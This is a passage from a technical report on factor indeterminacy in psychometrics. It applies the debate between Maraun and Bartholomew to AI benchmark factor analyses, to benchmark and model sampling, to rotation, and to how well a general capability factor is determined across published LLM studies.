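But a doctor who doubts the thermometer can use a better one, and temperature is defined without reference to either instrument. Critics of the posterior position deny that a common factor has a comparable definition.

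### Many factors that meet the definition

Michael Maraun, a psychometrician at Simon Fraser University, developed this criticism in the target article of a 1996 special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He called Bartholomew's view the posterior moment position and defended what he called the alternative solution position. He begins with the meaning of "common factor" and asks what must be true of a variable for it to count as a common factor of a set of tests.

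Maraun answers that the model's equations are the only criterion for being a common factor of the tests. When the model fits, infinitely many variables meet this criterion, as Factors A and B do in the five-test example. Each of them is fully a common factor, and no additional fact makes one of them the genuine factor.

The equation x² = 4 has two solutions, 2 and −2. Someone who gives "the solution" a 50% chance of being 2 has misunderstood the equation, because it doesn't single out one number for the probability to be about. Maraun thinks defenders of the posterior position make a mistake of this kind. They add to the model's mathematics an image of a single hidden trait behind the scores, then talk about uncertainty as if the mathematics had established that the trait exists.

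If Maraun is right, it is a mistake to call factors unobservable. Factor A in the previous section's table is a list of eight numbers, built from five test scores and a column of plus and minus ones, and anyone can read it. In the unpublished book-length manuscript *Myths and confusions*, Maraun (2003) counts unobservability among the myths of latent variable modelling, along with the idea that such a model can detect hidden things.

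A defender of the single factor can reply with the same equation. A surveyor who solves it to find the side of a square field with an area of 4 will discard −2, because a length can't be negative. The field had one side length before anyone wrote the equation down, so the two solutions show only that the equation doesn't fully describe the field.

If the equations define the factor, many factors satisfy a well-fitting model, so Model 4 has no single position on *the* factor. If the equations instead describe something that exists independently of them, Model 4 has one position on it, and the posterior distribution sensibly summarizes what we can infer about that position from the tests.

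Bartholomew's and Maraun's views share the same mathematics, so calculation can't decide between them. Suppose an analyst draws one random value from each test-taker's posterior distribution. Each value is ξ̂ plus √(1 − ρ²) times a normal random number independent of the tests, which is how Guttman constructs a valid factor. Bartholomew would call the resulting list a guess about the test-takers' hidden positions, while Maraun would call it another common factor. The posterior distribution can't be used to identify a single factor either, because every valid factor built this way has the same posterior distribution.

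### The replies of 1996

The special issue printed commentaries from both sides, which Peeters describes as often sharply conflicting. The psychometrician Roderick McDonald replied that if Maraun's argument works at all, it counts against far more than factor analysis. Researchers who discard the factor model because of indeterminacy, he argued, would also have to discard nearly all the technology of psychological measurement, including all of item response theory.

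Five pass/fail questions have only 32 possible patterns of answers, while ability in an IRT model can take any value on a continuous scale. People with the same pattern can therefore differ in ability in ways their answers don't reveal. This is why different ability variables can fit the same answers, just as different factors can fit the same data.

McDonald found this consequence unacceptable and avoided it by treating the tests as a sample from a larger domain of behavior, an argument about the choice of tests. McDonald conceded that this solution requires clearer concepts than most researchers bring to their tests. As an objection to Maraun, though, pointing to the consequence mainly shows how much indeterminacy would affect, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. A critic can accept that IRT abilities are indeterminate too, and add that long tests make the indeterminacy small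 enough to ignore.

Stanley Mulaik, another longtime defender of the factor model, challenged the constructed factors. Other contributors asked why a problem known since the 1920s had periodically disappeared from basic textbooks. The journal issue didn't end the dispute, but Peeters calls it the last treatment in the psychometric literature to include all sides.

### Factors as causes

Many researchers who use factor models would reject Maraun's starting point. They fit the model because they suspect that the tests have a common cause and want to learn about it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* is most commonly interpreted this way, as a real attribute that varies among people and causes their performance on cognitive tests. The article contrasts this interpretation with one in which *g* is a consequence of test performance, much as an average is.

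A variable made with coin tosses can satisfy every equation in the model without having caused anything. A realist, who takes the factor to be a real cause, would therefore not accept that variable as the factor. An example from Steiger, a critic of the factor model, helps show why. In records of house fires, the number of fire trucks correlates with the damage in dollars, because bigger fires bring more trucks and destroy more property. An analyst could combine trucks, damage and coin tosses into a variable that accounts for the correlation perfectly. Nobody would call this variable the size of the fire, since the fire was burning before the trucks arrived and an investigator can measure the burnt area directly.

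That example favors the realist because people knew about fires before they had any table of trucks and damage. With mental tests, the correlations are often the main evidence that the cause exists. The essay *Latent variables* warns against assuming that such variables exist just because textbooks discuss them, and calls them "hypotheses about reality". Such a hypothesis needs evidence other than the model that suggested it.

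Realists therefore look to outside evidence, such as whether the factor predicts success at school or at work. But Angelelli (2022), in *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling*, notes that when factor scores aren't unique, their correlations with outside variables are uncertain too. The size of this effect is surprising. Suppose that job performance correlates at r = 0.5 with the factor score from the five tests, and that the individual test results predict nothing about it beyond what the factor score does. The correlation between job performance and a valid factor can then be anywhere in the range

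ρr ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − r²))

By this report's calculation, a valid factor's correlation with job performance can range from 0.09 to 0.82. The same test results are therefore consistent with a factor that is almost unrelated to job performance and with one that predicts it very well.

A causal theory can shrink this range to a single value. If the researcher assumes that job performance is related to the tests only through the factor, the correlation must be 0.55. Very little of this narrowing comes from the new data. Under that assumption, job performance serves as a sixth test of the factor, with a loading of 0.55, and adding it raises ρ² only from 0.82 to 0.83.

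Other evidence can favor one candidate over the rest, if a researcher can observe the suspected cause directly, or change it and see all the test scores move. A critic will say that the observation or experiment then identified the cause, not the factor analysis. A realist can accept this, and claim only that factor analysis suggested a cause that other methods later confirmed, as statistical patterns often do in science. But this means that a factor without such confirmation remains a hypothesis, however well the model fits.

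### Indeterminacy as measurement uncertainty

Edward Rigdon, Jan-Michael Becker and Marko Sarstedt proposed in 2019 that psychologists should treat indeterminacy as physical scientists treat uncertainty. In metrology, the science of measurement, a result is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty, which includes random error but is broader. A laboratory can repeat a weighing until random error is negligible and still be uncertain about the mass, for example because the scale may be miscalibrated.

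Like Bartholomew, Rigdon and colleagues propose that researchers quantify the problem and report it, but their view is less reassuring. They distinguish the common factor, which belongs to a statistical model, from the conceptual variable that the researcher wants to measure, such as intelligence. Indeterminacy makes the link between the two less clear, so they consider it a fundamental threat to the validity of psychological measurement. On their view, a wide interval around an intelligence score means that the score is imprecise, and it also weakens the grounds for thinking that the score measures intelligence at all.

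The comparison with metrology also has a limit. Uncertainty in a weighing is uncertainty about mass, which physicists define without reference to any particular scale. Uncertainty about a factor requires a similarly independent definition of the factor, and Maraun disputes that there is one. Metrologists call a related problem definitional uncertainty, which arises when a quantity isn't described in enough detail to fix a single value. A factor known only through its loadings fits that description well. Repeating the tests won't reduce this uncertainty, but defining the factor more precisely might.

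### Does a posterior distribution solve the problem?

Peeters agrees that analysts should report the uncertainty, but argues that doing so restates the problem without solving it. This argument doesn't depend on Maraun's view of definitions. Peeters treats the factor as a cause of the test scores and asks whether an analyst can recover it from the posterior distribution.

The most plausible position for each test-taker is the center of the posterior distribution, ξ̂. Taken together, these positions vary less than the model requires, so they describe a population that the model excludes. To meet the model's requirements, an analyst must make Guttman's arbitrary addition to the scores, and the width of the posterior distribution measures how large that addition must be.

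A Bayesian can fairly reply that the center of a distribution is only a summary. Averages of many guesses vary less than the guesses do, and a set of random draws from the posterior distributions does satisfy the model. This answers the objection about broken rules, but it doesn't identify which set of draws is right, and Peeters's conclusion holds on that point.

Another part of the argument is less convincing. To illustrate radical disagreement, Peeters takes a factor with a ρ² of 0.5 and moves the scores to the upper or the lower end of their 95% intervals, which makes nearly all positions positive in one case and nearly all negative in the other. But the model requires positions to average zero, and if test-takers' errors are independent, they will almost never all lie in the same direction. Guttman's constructions make the point better because they keep the average at zero and meet all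 the model's other requirements.

To remedy factor indeterminacy, Peeters recommends using a very large number of tests. Traditional behavioral surveys seldom have that many, and Peeters suggests that the factor model may be the wrong tool for them.

### What an evaluator can report about one AI model

The table applies these positions to Models 2 and 4 of the invented example, where ρ² is 0.82. Its figures were calculated for this report on the assumption that the loadings are exactly right.

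| Position | What the evaluator can report | What the evaluator can't claim from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Components | On this weighted sum of five tests, Model 2 scored 0.82 and Model 4 scored 0.20. | That the sum reflects a cause, or that the order would hold on other tests |
| Posterior | Model 2 has about an 85% chance of being higher on the factor. Model 4 is probably between −0.63 and 1.03. | That Model 2 is definitely higher |
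| Alternative solution | Model 2 is higher on some factors that fit the data and Model 4 is higher on others. Any two of these factors correlate at 0.64 or more. | That either AI model has a position on "the" factor |
| Realist | If a common cause with these loadings exists, the posterior figures apply to it. | That the cause exists, or that it is the ability the factor is named after |
| Measurement uncertainty | Model 4 scored 0.20, with a standard uncertainty of 0.42 due to indeterminacy. | That the score measures the intended concept |

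The choice of position matters much less for rankings when there are enough strong tests. At a ρ² of 0.99, any two valid factors correlate at 0.98 or more, so even someone who believes in many factors can treat them as nearly interchangeable for most purposes. The realist still has to ask what the factor's cause is, because a highly determinate factor can have the wrong name.

The positions differ most over claims about a single AI model. Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold at 1 on the factor and wants to show that Model 4 is below it. Under the posterior position, the evaluator can give this a probability of 97%. A defender of the alternative solution position can accept the same figure as a statement about groups, because on any valid factor built with normal random numbers, 97% of the AI models with exactly Model 4's test scores will be below the threshold. But whether Model 4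 itself is below the threshold depends on the factor. Given a large enough set of AI models, there are valid factors that place Model 4 at 1.05, above the threshold. The test results can't rule these factors out, so an evaluator who wants to dismiss them needs a reason from outside the five tests, such as direct evidence about what Model 4 can do.

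## How the choice of benchmarks and models changes the factor

An evaluator who can't tell whether Model 4 is above the danger threshold could run more tests, which would raise ρ² if the new tests fit the factor model. But the new tests and the AI models that take them also influence which of the rival factors the evaluator measures.

### Two extensions of the same tests

Mulaik and McDonald analyzed this problem for a single common factor in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* (1978) and restated the argument for nonspecialists in a 1979 review. The argument is easiest to follow with the five-test example and its two valid factors, A and B.

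Suppose an evaluator adds tests on which each score equals a loading times Factor A, plus a unique factor unrelated to anything else. Factor A's correlation with each original test equals that test's loading, so the correlation between a new test and an original one equals the product of their loadings. The enlarged set therefore fits the one-factor model perfectly, and the loadings of the five original tests don't change. With enough new tests, the evaluator's factor scores converge on Factor A.

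A second evaluator does the same with Factor B. The fit is again perfect and the original tests keep their loadings, but the scores converge on B. A and B correlate at 0.64, the value of γ for the original tests. The first evaluator will rank Model 4 above Model 2, while the second will rank it far below. Mulaik and McDonald conclude that an infinite series of tests has a unique factor, but that this doesn't make the factor of the original tests unique, because a different series can determine a different one.

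The disagreement can arise with a finite number of tests. Suppose each evaluator adds 20 tests with loadings of 0.7. By this report's calculation, each evaluator's factor then looks nearly determinate, with a ρ² of 0.96 and a γ of 0.92, yet the two evaluators' factor scores correlate at only 0.74. The coefficients are correct, but each describes only one evaluator's 25 tests.

The evaluators would not discover the problem if each only published its own leaderboard, but they could by giving both sets of new tests to the same AI models. Two tests from the same evaluator correlate at 0.49, but tests from different evaluators correlate at only 0.31, so a single factor no longer fits.

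Such a split can occur only if the new tests share something that the original five leave undetermined. One evaluator might add computer tasks that take hours, while the other adds closed-book questions. If AI models with identical scores on the original tests differ in how well they sustain long tasks, the two extended sets of tests will produce different factors. The correlation between these factors falls as low as γ only if the extensions shift the factor in exactly opposite directions, which would be a coincidence. If the directions are unrelated, the correlation is 0.82, which is more typical.

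McDonald had rejected Guttman's index in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy* (1974). He argued that a factor is unobservable and uniquely defined, though numerically indeterminate, and that the index is therefore inconsistent with the model's foundations in probability theory. But the 1978 argument uses γ to measure the worst possible disagreement between two evaluators who start from the same tests, and that use doesn't depend on the dispute.

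### What a test domain must specify

Two evaluators will converge on the same factor if they agree beforehand on the test domain, the full set of tests from which they sample. To do this, they need a rule for deciding which tests belong. If they admit a test because it correlates well with the others, Steiger's charge of circularity applies, since Factor A's tests and Factor B's tests both pass that check. The rule has to be based on what a test contains, and they have to apply it before looking at any correlations.

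They also need to agree on how much weight each kind of test gets. If the abilities behind coding and writing correlate at 0.64, an average that gives coding 90% of the weight correlates at only 0.75 with one that gives it 10%. Testing conditions also matter, because an AI model may have a different profile when it has a good scaffold, several attempts and a large reasoning budget than when it answers once. Finally, someone has to check that tests drawn from the whole domain fit a single factor. If they don't, the domain still has an average score, but it has no general factor for the tests to determine.

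"All useful AI tasks" meets none of these requirements. It doesn't specify who the tasks must be useful to, whether fixing software bugs counts as one task or a million, or what the testing conditions are. The set also changes as AI models make some work worthless and other work possible. It may be the wrong set for a safety claim, since some of the most dangerous tasks are useful to almost nobody.

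A narrower domain is easier to specify. An evaluator could define one as all bug reports filed in 2026 for a listed set of public software projects, with one attempt, two hours and a standard scaffold, and then draw a random sample. The resulting score would support claims only about work of that kind. Few benchmarks are defined even this precisely. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that designers often give a weak definition of the quality they measure. Its first recommendation is to define that quality, and another is to build a dataset that represents the task.

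### Thousands of questions, ten benchmarks

A benchmark with thousands of questions determines the ability those questions share very well, but that ability is not the same as a general factor across benchmarks. Everything peculiar to the benchmark, such as its subject or format, affects all of its questions together, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't average out these effects.

The table below shows the difference for an invented set of benchmarks. Each question loads 0.4 on its benchmark's ability, and each ability loads 0.7 on the general factor.

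| Design | Total questions | ρ² of each benchmark's ability, from its own questions | ρ² of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 benchmarks, 100 questions each | 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.897 |
| 10 benchmarks, 1,000 questions each | 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| 20 benchmarks, 100 questions each | 2,000 | 0.950 | 0.946 |

Using ten times as many questions barely improves how well the scores determine the general factor. Even infinitely many questions would raise its ρ² only to 0.906, the value for ten perfectly measured abilities with loadings of 0.7. Doubling the number of benchmarks helps far more and takes only a fifth as many questions as the tenfold increase.

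It is a mistake to enter all 10,000 questions in the formula as if they were separate tests of the general factor. Each question has a loading of 0.28 on that factor (0.4 × 0.7), so the formula gives a ρ² of 0.999. This value is wrong because the formula assumes that unique factors are uncorrelated, and questions from the same benchmark share more than the general factor.

Counting benchmarks is therefore safer than counting questions, but one benchmark may contain several distinct tests. BBH, for example, is a reasoning benchmark that combines 23 different tasks. Two benchmarks with different names may also draw on almost the same skill. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 introduced in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure. An evaluator could use such an audit to decide when to split a benchmark and when to merge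 two.

### AI models as a sample

The loadings also depend on which AI models are in the sample. Developers made many of the models on public leaderboards by retraining, merging or compressing the same few base models, so each additional derivative adds little evidence about how benchmarks correlate in general.

Correlations between benchmarks can be much less precise when many of the AI models are related. Suppose 4,000 models belong to 40 families of 100, and scores on each benchmark correlate at 0.7 within a family. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlations between benchmarks are about as precise as those from 80 independent models, by this report's calculation. An evaluator can look for this problem by refitting the factor several times, leaving out a different developer's models each time.

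Analyses of single questions often have another problem, which is that there are more questions than AI models. For example, the LiveCodeBench table has 72 AI models and 1,055 problems. Even if every cell were full, the scores of 72 models could vary in at most 71 independent directions. Hundreds of exact linear relations among the problems would therefore hold in the sample whatever abilities the models had, and a flexible factor model can fit some of these relations as if they were real structure.

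Saturation reduces the number of questions that a factor analysis can use. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 12 configurations of AI models on Spain's entrance examinations for specialty training in four health professions. All 12 correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 questions in the main comparison (81%). Those questions can't contribute to any correlation, because scores on them don't vary. Only the other 160 can distinguish the configurations, which were just four AI models with different prompts and, for one of them, different levels of reasoning effort.

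Even without saturation, determinacy is lower in a group of similar AI models than in a mixed group, because equally precise tests have to detect smaller differences. If the tests work the same way in both groups, s is proportional to the variance of the factor. In the five-test example, suppose the factor's standard deviation is half as large among the frontier models as in the whole set. Its variance is then a quarter as large, so s falls from 4.6 to 1.15, ρ² from 0.82 to 0.53 and γ from 0.64 to 0.07.

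Adding a few hundred old, weak AI models to the table raises ρ² but adds no information about which frontier model is ahead. The group of models also changes when nobody chooses to change it, because developers release new ones every few months. As the weakest models drop out and the strongest reach the top of a benchmark's scale, that benchmark's loading can fall from high to almost zero. A loading table therefore needs a date and a list of AI models as much as a list of benchmarks.

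### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined several of these problems together by analyzing more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and knowledge across many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

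They first used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which questions load on which factors and then test how well that structure reproduces the correlations. Because there were many questions, they repeatedly analyzed small subsets and combined the results. Of the six structures they compared, the one with six uncorrelated factors, one per benchmark, fit worst, with an error index (RMSEA) of 0.09. A single general factor had an RMSEA of 0.06. They preferred a bifactor model, with an RMSEA of 0.05, in which every question loads on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark, and all the factors are uncorrelated.

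A more flexible version, which let the specific factors correlate, had the lowest error, 0.04, but was much worse at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it ranked the correct one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the plain bifactor model. The model with six unrelated factors also reached 95%, so the evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, not from better predictions.

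The researchers then shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random. Flexible structures still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark names describe real abilities. Every structure also underestimated the correlations between questions from different benchmarks. This is a reason for caution about determinacy estimates, because the formula for ρ² assumes that the factors explain all the correlations.

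Their second method, generalizability theory, divides the variation in scores among its sources, where each score is one AI model's result on one benchmark. The table gives their estimates from the version of the analysis that leaves out model size, except that it adds together the smaller interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
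|---|---|
| Benchmark (some are harder than others) | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, such as chat-tuned or merged | 1.9% |
| Architecture, contributor and deployment type in combination | 8.0% |
| Other interactions that don't involve the benchmark | 4.5% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The largest share of the variance comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, which don't affect rankings because a hard benchmark is hard for every model. Contributor, architecture and deployment type account for about 27% of the variance through effects that hold across benchmarks. About 15% comes from effects that change from one benchmark to another, so a different choice of benchmarks would favor different groups of AI models. The contributor's share is larger than those of architecture and deployment type combined.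 However, "contributor" is a loose grouping that also reflects how well a submission is documented and unrecorded differences in training, and Hardy and colleagues caution against treating it as an effect of particular people. They also regard the estimates for complex interactions as descriptive, because the leaderboard contains few of the possible combinations. The share from three-way interactions falls from 8.0% to 4.7% when the analysis includes model size.

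Finally, they ranked the AI models on the general factor, adjusting for some of these influences, and compared the result with the leaderboard. The two rankings correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the AI models in the leaderboard's top tenth stay there. But only one of the roughly 40 AI models in its top 1% stays in the top 1%. The researchers attribute this instability to noise from the leaderboard's ecosystem. Imprecision in the general factor may also contribute, because a small error can reorder AI models with close scores.

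The study's general factor has a reliability of 0.97. This figure measures how stable the factor's relation to model size is, not how well the questions determine an AI model's position on the factor. *Quantifying construct validity* also tries to separate model size from capability. Hardy and colleagues add that their AI models aren't representative of all language models, and that bifactor analyses of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor. Nobody has established whether the same is true for AI models.

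### Human tests in language models

For many human tests, psychologists already have loadings from large samples, but evaluators can't reuse them for language models. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, explains that the loadings describe the population in which psychologists estimated them, and a language model doesn't come from that population. A determinacy coefficient calculated from human loadings therefore applies only to humans.

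Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the answers of people and three language models to two established personality questionnaires. They found that the latent structures of the people's and the models' answers differed. They concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have those traits at all.

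Answering habits can produce part of the difference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers could look internally consistent even where the human five-factor model fit badly. If AI models differ in how readily they agree, this alone can create a common factor, and with enough questions the factor will be highly determinate. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 56 language models with questionnaires and behavioral tasks.

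In *Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), 37 AI models answered surveys in place of people. Their answers reproduced the direction of the relations between human traits, but they varied too little, differed too little from one AI model to the next and were too coherent. Excess coherence raises the correlations among questions, and therefore the computed ρ². On the study's overall score for resemblance to human data, the best AI model reached 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 of a purely statistical simulation fitted to other people's answers. The real answers of the people the AI models stood in for reached 0.89.

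Two factor structures can also resemble each other by chance. Researchers often compare loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, for which 1 means proportional loadings, and treat values above 0.95 as a sign that two factors are the same. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people phrase requests for advice from chatbots, tested the coefficient on shuffled data with no real structure. The average was 0.38, one comparison in twenty exceeded 0.67, and the highest reached 0.97. The calculation first rotates one set of factors to match the other, which makes a chance resemblance more likely. A claim that humans and AI models have the same factors therefore needs a comparison with shuffled data.

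On tests of knowledge and skill, researchers can compare which questions are difficult for people and which are difficult for AI. In García-Hidalgo's data, the share of people who answered a question correctly correlated at 0.40 with the share of AI configurations that did. A simulation suggests that the correlation would have been about 0.63 if the AI models had simply been better than the people on a single common ability. The gap is evidence against one shared scale, but its size depends on how the simulation represents that scale, and the data include very few AI models.

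In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared people and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of a test, which can reveal questions that favor one group even when overall ability is equal. One of their two procedures flagged ten of the 22 questions on a chemistry test and ten of the 40 on a university entrance test. Students were correct 92% of the time on the sixth chemistry question and 48% on the seventeenth, while chatbots were correct 48% and 98% of the time. The chatbot answers came from 20 runs of each of six chatbots, which provide much less independent evidence than 120 students would. Even so, gaps of 44 and 50 percentage points in opposite directions are hard to explain if each question is equally difficult for both groups.

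### How many factors, and which axes

Researchers must decide how many factors to keep, and a common rule is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. Even random scores correlate somewhat in a finite sample, so some directions in the data will contain more variance than others by chance. Researchers therefore compare the variance along each successive direction in the real data (its eigenvalue) with the corresponding value in random data of the same size, and keep factors for as long as the real value is larger.

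This makes the number of factors depend on sample size. With ten tests, random scores for 30 AI models typically have a largest eigenvalue a little above 2, compared with about 1.1 for 4,000 models. The analysis can therefore easily reject a weak factor in the smaller sample that it would keep in the larger one. The rows of random data are also independent, so if most of the 4,000 real models are related, the threshold is too low, and the analysis may keep factors that only distinguish one model family from another.

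*semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analyzing questionnaires, illustrates the effect in humans. Parallel analysis of 874,434 people's answers to a Big Five personality test suggested ten factors. The researchers kept five, as the theory prescribes, and obtained the familiar traits. They suspect the enormous sample made parallel analysis count trivial factors, but they didn't test this.

In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five language models produced survey responses to one questionnaire about how students regulate their own learning. The theory behind the questionnaire has five factors. Parallel analysis suggested four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. Claude's five factors still differed from the theory's, since one of them merged three of the theoretical factors. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* reports a similar result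 from running its analysis twice, the second time with a stronger AI model to extract features from the conversations. Both runs gave six factors, but two of those from the first run were less stable across datasets. Researchers who analyze safety benchmarks disagree over whether there are two factors or three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports three.

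Even when everyone agrees on two factors, the choice of rotation can change how the factors are interpreted. The next table gives three solutions for six invented benchmarks, three of knowledge and three of multi-step computer work. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.58 and those of different kinds at 0.26. All three solutions reproduce these correlations exactly.

| Axes | Loadings of knowledge benchmarks | Loadings of computer-work benchmarks | Likely description | ρ² of the two factors |
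|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.65 and 0.40 | 0.65 and −0.40 | General capability, plus a trade-off between knowledge and computer work | 0.86 and 0.70 |
| Varimax | 0.74 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.74 | Two independent abilities | 0.78 and 0.78 |
| Oblique | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 | Two related abilities, correlating at 0.45 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

Varimax is a rotation that makes each factor's squared loadings as unequal as possible while keeping the factors uncorrelated, whereas an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Because a general factor's loadings are all similar, varimax tends to break it up. The data are consistent with both the solution that has a general factor and the varimax solution, so a developer who reports the former can say that general capability accounts for 73% of the variance the benchmarks share, while one who reports the latter can say that there is no general capability.

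Rotation also changes the determinacy of the reported factors. In the unrotated solution, the tests determine general capability fairly well, but γ for the trade-off factor is only 0.39. A claim that an AI model is unusually good at computer work for its level of knowledge depends on that second factor, even if the published table shows only the varimax axes, whose equal γ values look reassuring.

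Rescaling can hide these differences in published scores. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) chooses the number of factors by parallel analysis, applies varimax, calculates regression scores and then rescales the scores on every factor to a variance of 1. This last step is common and makes scores easier to compare. But the variance of an ordinary regression score equals ρ², so before rescaling, scores on a poorly determined factor are less spread out than scores on a well-determined one. After rescaling, a reader can recover the difference only from the loadings and the correlations among the factors.

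## How well the general capability factor is determined

Rescaled scores don't show how well the tests determine each factor, but this can be calculated from the loadings and correlations published in several studies of AI capability. All values of ρ² and γ in this section are this report's own calculations. Unless otherwise noted, they assume that the fitted models are correct.

### Ten benchmarks, one factor

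The clearest case is Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis of 156 AI models, which is also the source of the three loadings in the opening section. They took the scores from Artificial Analysis and used principal axis factoring, which fits only the variance the benchmarks share. Parallel analysis pointed to a single factor. The last column of the table gives each benchmark's contribution to s, which is λ²/(1 − λ²).

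| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 8.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding problems | 0.926 | 6.02 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 5.67 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 3.27 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 3.11 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 2.87 |
| Terminal Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 2.28 |
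| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 0.825 | 2.13 |
| τ-Bench | Conversations that require tools | 0.818 | 2.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 0.768 | 1.44 |

The contributions add up to s = 36.8, so ρ² is 0.974 and γ is 0.947. A reader who knew only that the factor accounts for 75% of the variance could estimate these as 0.968 and 0.935 by assuming equal loadings. The actual values are a little higher because the benchmarks with the highest loadings add disproportionately to s.

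With a ρ² of 0.974, the typical distance between an AI model's score and its position on the factor is 0.16 standard deviations. On the posterior view, one model has a 95% chance of being higher on the factor than another if its score is 0.38 standard deviations higher. Near the middle of a table of 156 normally distributed models, that gap is about 24 places. On the alternative solution view, the two valid factors that differ most rank about a tenth of all pairs of models in opposite orders. On either view, the scores establish the broad ranking but not the order of models with similar scores.

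The result doesn't depend on any one benchmark. Without GPQA Diamond, ρ² is still 0.966. Some of the ten benchmarks overlap in content, which would make s too high. But keeping only one benchmark for each of six kinds of task (science, coding, long documents, mathematics, instructions and command-line work) still gives a ρ² of 0.962 and a γ of 0.925. Budescu's correction for sample size lowers the ρ² for all ten benchmarks only to 0.972. Even if the 156 AI models are so closely related that they amount to 30 independent ones, the corrected ρ² is still 0.962.

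Checking the fit is harder because the paper reports the loadings but not the correlations behind them. If some pairs of benchmarks correlate much more than the product of their loadings, the true ρ² is lower than 0.974. The six-benchmark figure is less affected by this problem because it leaves out the most obvious overlaps.

### Twelve tests and a factor close to mathematics

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), an earlier and larger study, used a more complicated statistical model. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public repository. Many were slight variants of one another, so they removed models with nearly identical scores and then models with similar names and the same size, which left 591. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

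They had expected the 12 tests to measure reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialized knowledge, with a general ability underlying all four. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor fit poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.814, below the 0.95 they regarded as acceptable. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor on all the tests and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of very similar tests share variance that the factors didn't explain. The tests' loadings on the general factor average 0.81, and that factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people.

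Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This is the share of variance in the plain sum of the test scores that comes from the general factor, so it equals the squared correlation between the sum and the factor. The best weighted sum tracks the factor at least as closely as the plain sum does, so ρ² is at least 0.94 and γ is at least 0.88.

The value of 0.94 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The 12 loadings average 0.81, so they sum to 9.72, and the square of that sum is 94.5. The published correlations imply that the sum of the 12 standardized scores has a variance of 108.1. Dividing 94.5 by 108.1 gives 0.87, which guarantees only that γ is at least 0.75.

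A single loading gives a better bound. A mathematics composite of 53 questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics loads at 0.96 on the general factor, so it alone accounts for 92% of the factor's variance. Dividing its correlations with the four other mathematics tests by 0.96 gives their approximate loadings, which range from 0.66 to 0.83. Together the five tests give a ρ² of 0.94, and adding the knowledge and reading tests at their average loadings raises it to 0.95, with a γ of 0.90. The bound of 0.88 is therefore about right, regardless of the problem with omega.

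But how well the factor is determined depends heavily on that one composite. Without it, ρ² drops to 0.89 and γ to 0.77. The composite has a reliability of 0.93, and the general factor explains 0.92 of its variance, so the general factor accounts for almost all of the composite's reliable variance. In this model, "general ability" is therefore close to skill at those 53 questions.

A different model of the same scores would give a different general factor. Three composites of specialized knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. A single factor fitted to all 12 tests fits poorly, but it would nearly coincide with these composites and have a ρ² above 0.99. The three composites together correlate at only about 0.88 with the general factor of the bifactor model. Two variables with that correlation rank about one in six pairs of AI models in opposite orders. The choice between the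 single-factor and bifactor models can therefore change the ranking at least as much as indeterminacy does within the bifactor model, even though both general factors have a high ρ².

### Narrower factors

Claims about particular abilities rest on narrower factors, which often have fewer tests or weaker loadings. In the bifactor model, for example, the loadings on the knowledge and reading factor average 0.50. This factor represents how much better or worse an AI model does on knowledge and reading tests than its general ability predicts.

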